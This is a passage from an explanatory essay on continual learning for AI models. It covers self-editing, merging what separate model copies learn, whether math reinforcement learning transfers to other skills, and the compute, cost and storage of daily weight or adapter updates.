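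An edit like this can correct an unwanted behavior throughout a model in a few hours on one chip. Nobody has yet used the method to teach a model a new fact or a customer's preferences. Fan and colleagues want a person to evaluate and approve each model that edits itself, which would be practical for one model a month but not for a million models that change every night.

### Lessons from many copies

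AI systems could have a large advantage over people if they learned on the job. A thousand copies of a model could work at a thousand firms, and each could gain what all the others had learned. Patel expects such a system would soon surpass any human, even without better algorithms. At present, whatever one copy learns stays in its own context or notes.

Pooling the notes is easy, but a rule that holds at one firm may be wrong at the next, which is the problem Cheng and colleagues found. Pooling weights is harder. Suppose one copy of the two-weight network has learned the new question, which moved its first weight from 1 to 3, while another copy's first weight is still 1. Averaging them gives 2, which keeps only half of the change. With a thousand copies, averaging almost erases a lesson that only one has learned. Adding up the changes would preserve it, but if two copies have learned it,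 the weight rises to 5 and the answer is wrong again.

Developers can avoid this by collecting records from all the copies and training the next model on them together. This works like replay, but it is slow, and many customers won't let their records leave the company.

### Skills that are hard to mark

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which explains much of why current models are better at some tasks than others. If training in checkable subjects made models better at everything else, developers wouldn't need a way to grade every skill.

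The evidence is mixed on whether training a model in one skill improves its others. Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics alone by two methods. Reinforcement learning led to gains in other subjects too, while training the model to copy worked solutions often made it lose general abilities.

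Behrouz and colleagues saw a similar contrast within mathematics. A small model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 49.8% to 47.3% with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and rose to 51.0% with reinforcement learning. One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the weights less than imitating someone else's answers does.

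Even if skills learned from mathematics transfer well, a model would still need to learn things specific to a particular workplace. Feedback there is scarce and often late. A manager may correct a report once, and a customer may leave because of a mistake made months earlier. People learn from single events like these, but reinforcement learning usually compares many attempts at the same task, which an agent can't make with a real customer.

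### What daily learning would cost

Daily updates take little compute. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active weights, on a day's experience of 100,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that in 30 seconds. The 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle perform almost 10 billion such updates a day, more than one for every person on Earth.

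A single pass over the raw text teaches a model little, as the SQuAD results show. A more realistic update would include several restatements of the material, some replay of old material and tests of the result. If this takes a hundred times as much computation, each update would take 50 minutes on one chip, and the same chips could serve about 100 million people if they did nothing else. At $10 an hour for the chip, the update would cost about $8. Keeping three years of experience in an agent's context would cost about $4,400 a day at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, so daily training would be a much cheaper way to give a model a long memory, if it worked.

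Storing the results is a bigger problem, at least if every user has a private copy of all the weights. The table shows how many people's memories would fit in the 48,000 racks that hold those chips, leaving no room for anything else:

| Stored for each person | Size | People |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of Mistral Large 4, at 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 760,000 |
| Three years of text in DeepSeek's KV cache | 39 GB | 20 million |
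| An adapter with 0.1% as many weights, at 16 bits | 2 GB | 380 million |

Updating every weight takes still more memory during training. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per weight, covering the weights, their gradients and the running averages. For this model that is about 17 terabytes, more than a GB200 rack holds. Giving each user a private copy of the model also makes serving slow, because batching saves bandwidth only when users share the same weights.

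Adapters avoid most of this overhead because all users share the main weights and the software can keep idle adapters on disk. Three years of text at 40,000 tokens a day takes up about 200 megabytes, a tenth the size of the adapter in the table. It is unknown whether an adapter this small can hold the skills a job requires, but the obstacle would be the training method rather than the adapter's size.

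More chips would help researchers look for a better method, though the published experiments have needed few of them. SEAL and the sleep method were tried on small models, and Fan's team used one chip for each of the sessions that produced its largest gains. Researchers can also save time by replaying a recorded year of work. If each day's update takes 30 seconds, all 365 take about three hours on one chip, and researchers can then test whether the model retains in December what it learned in January. But a recording can't show how colleagues would have reacted to the model's own mistakes, so testing whether an agent learns a job by doing it still has to happen in real time.
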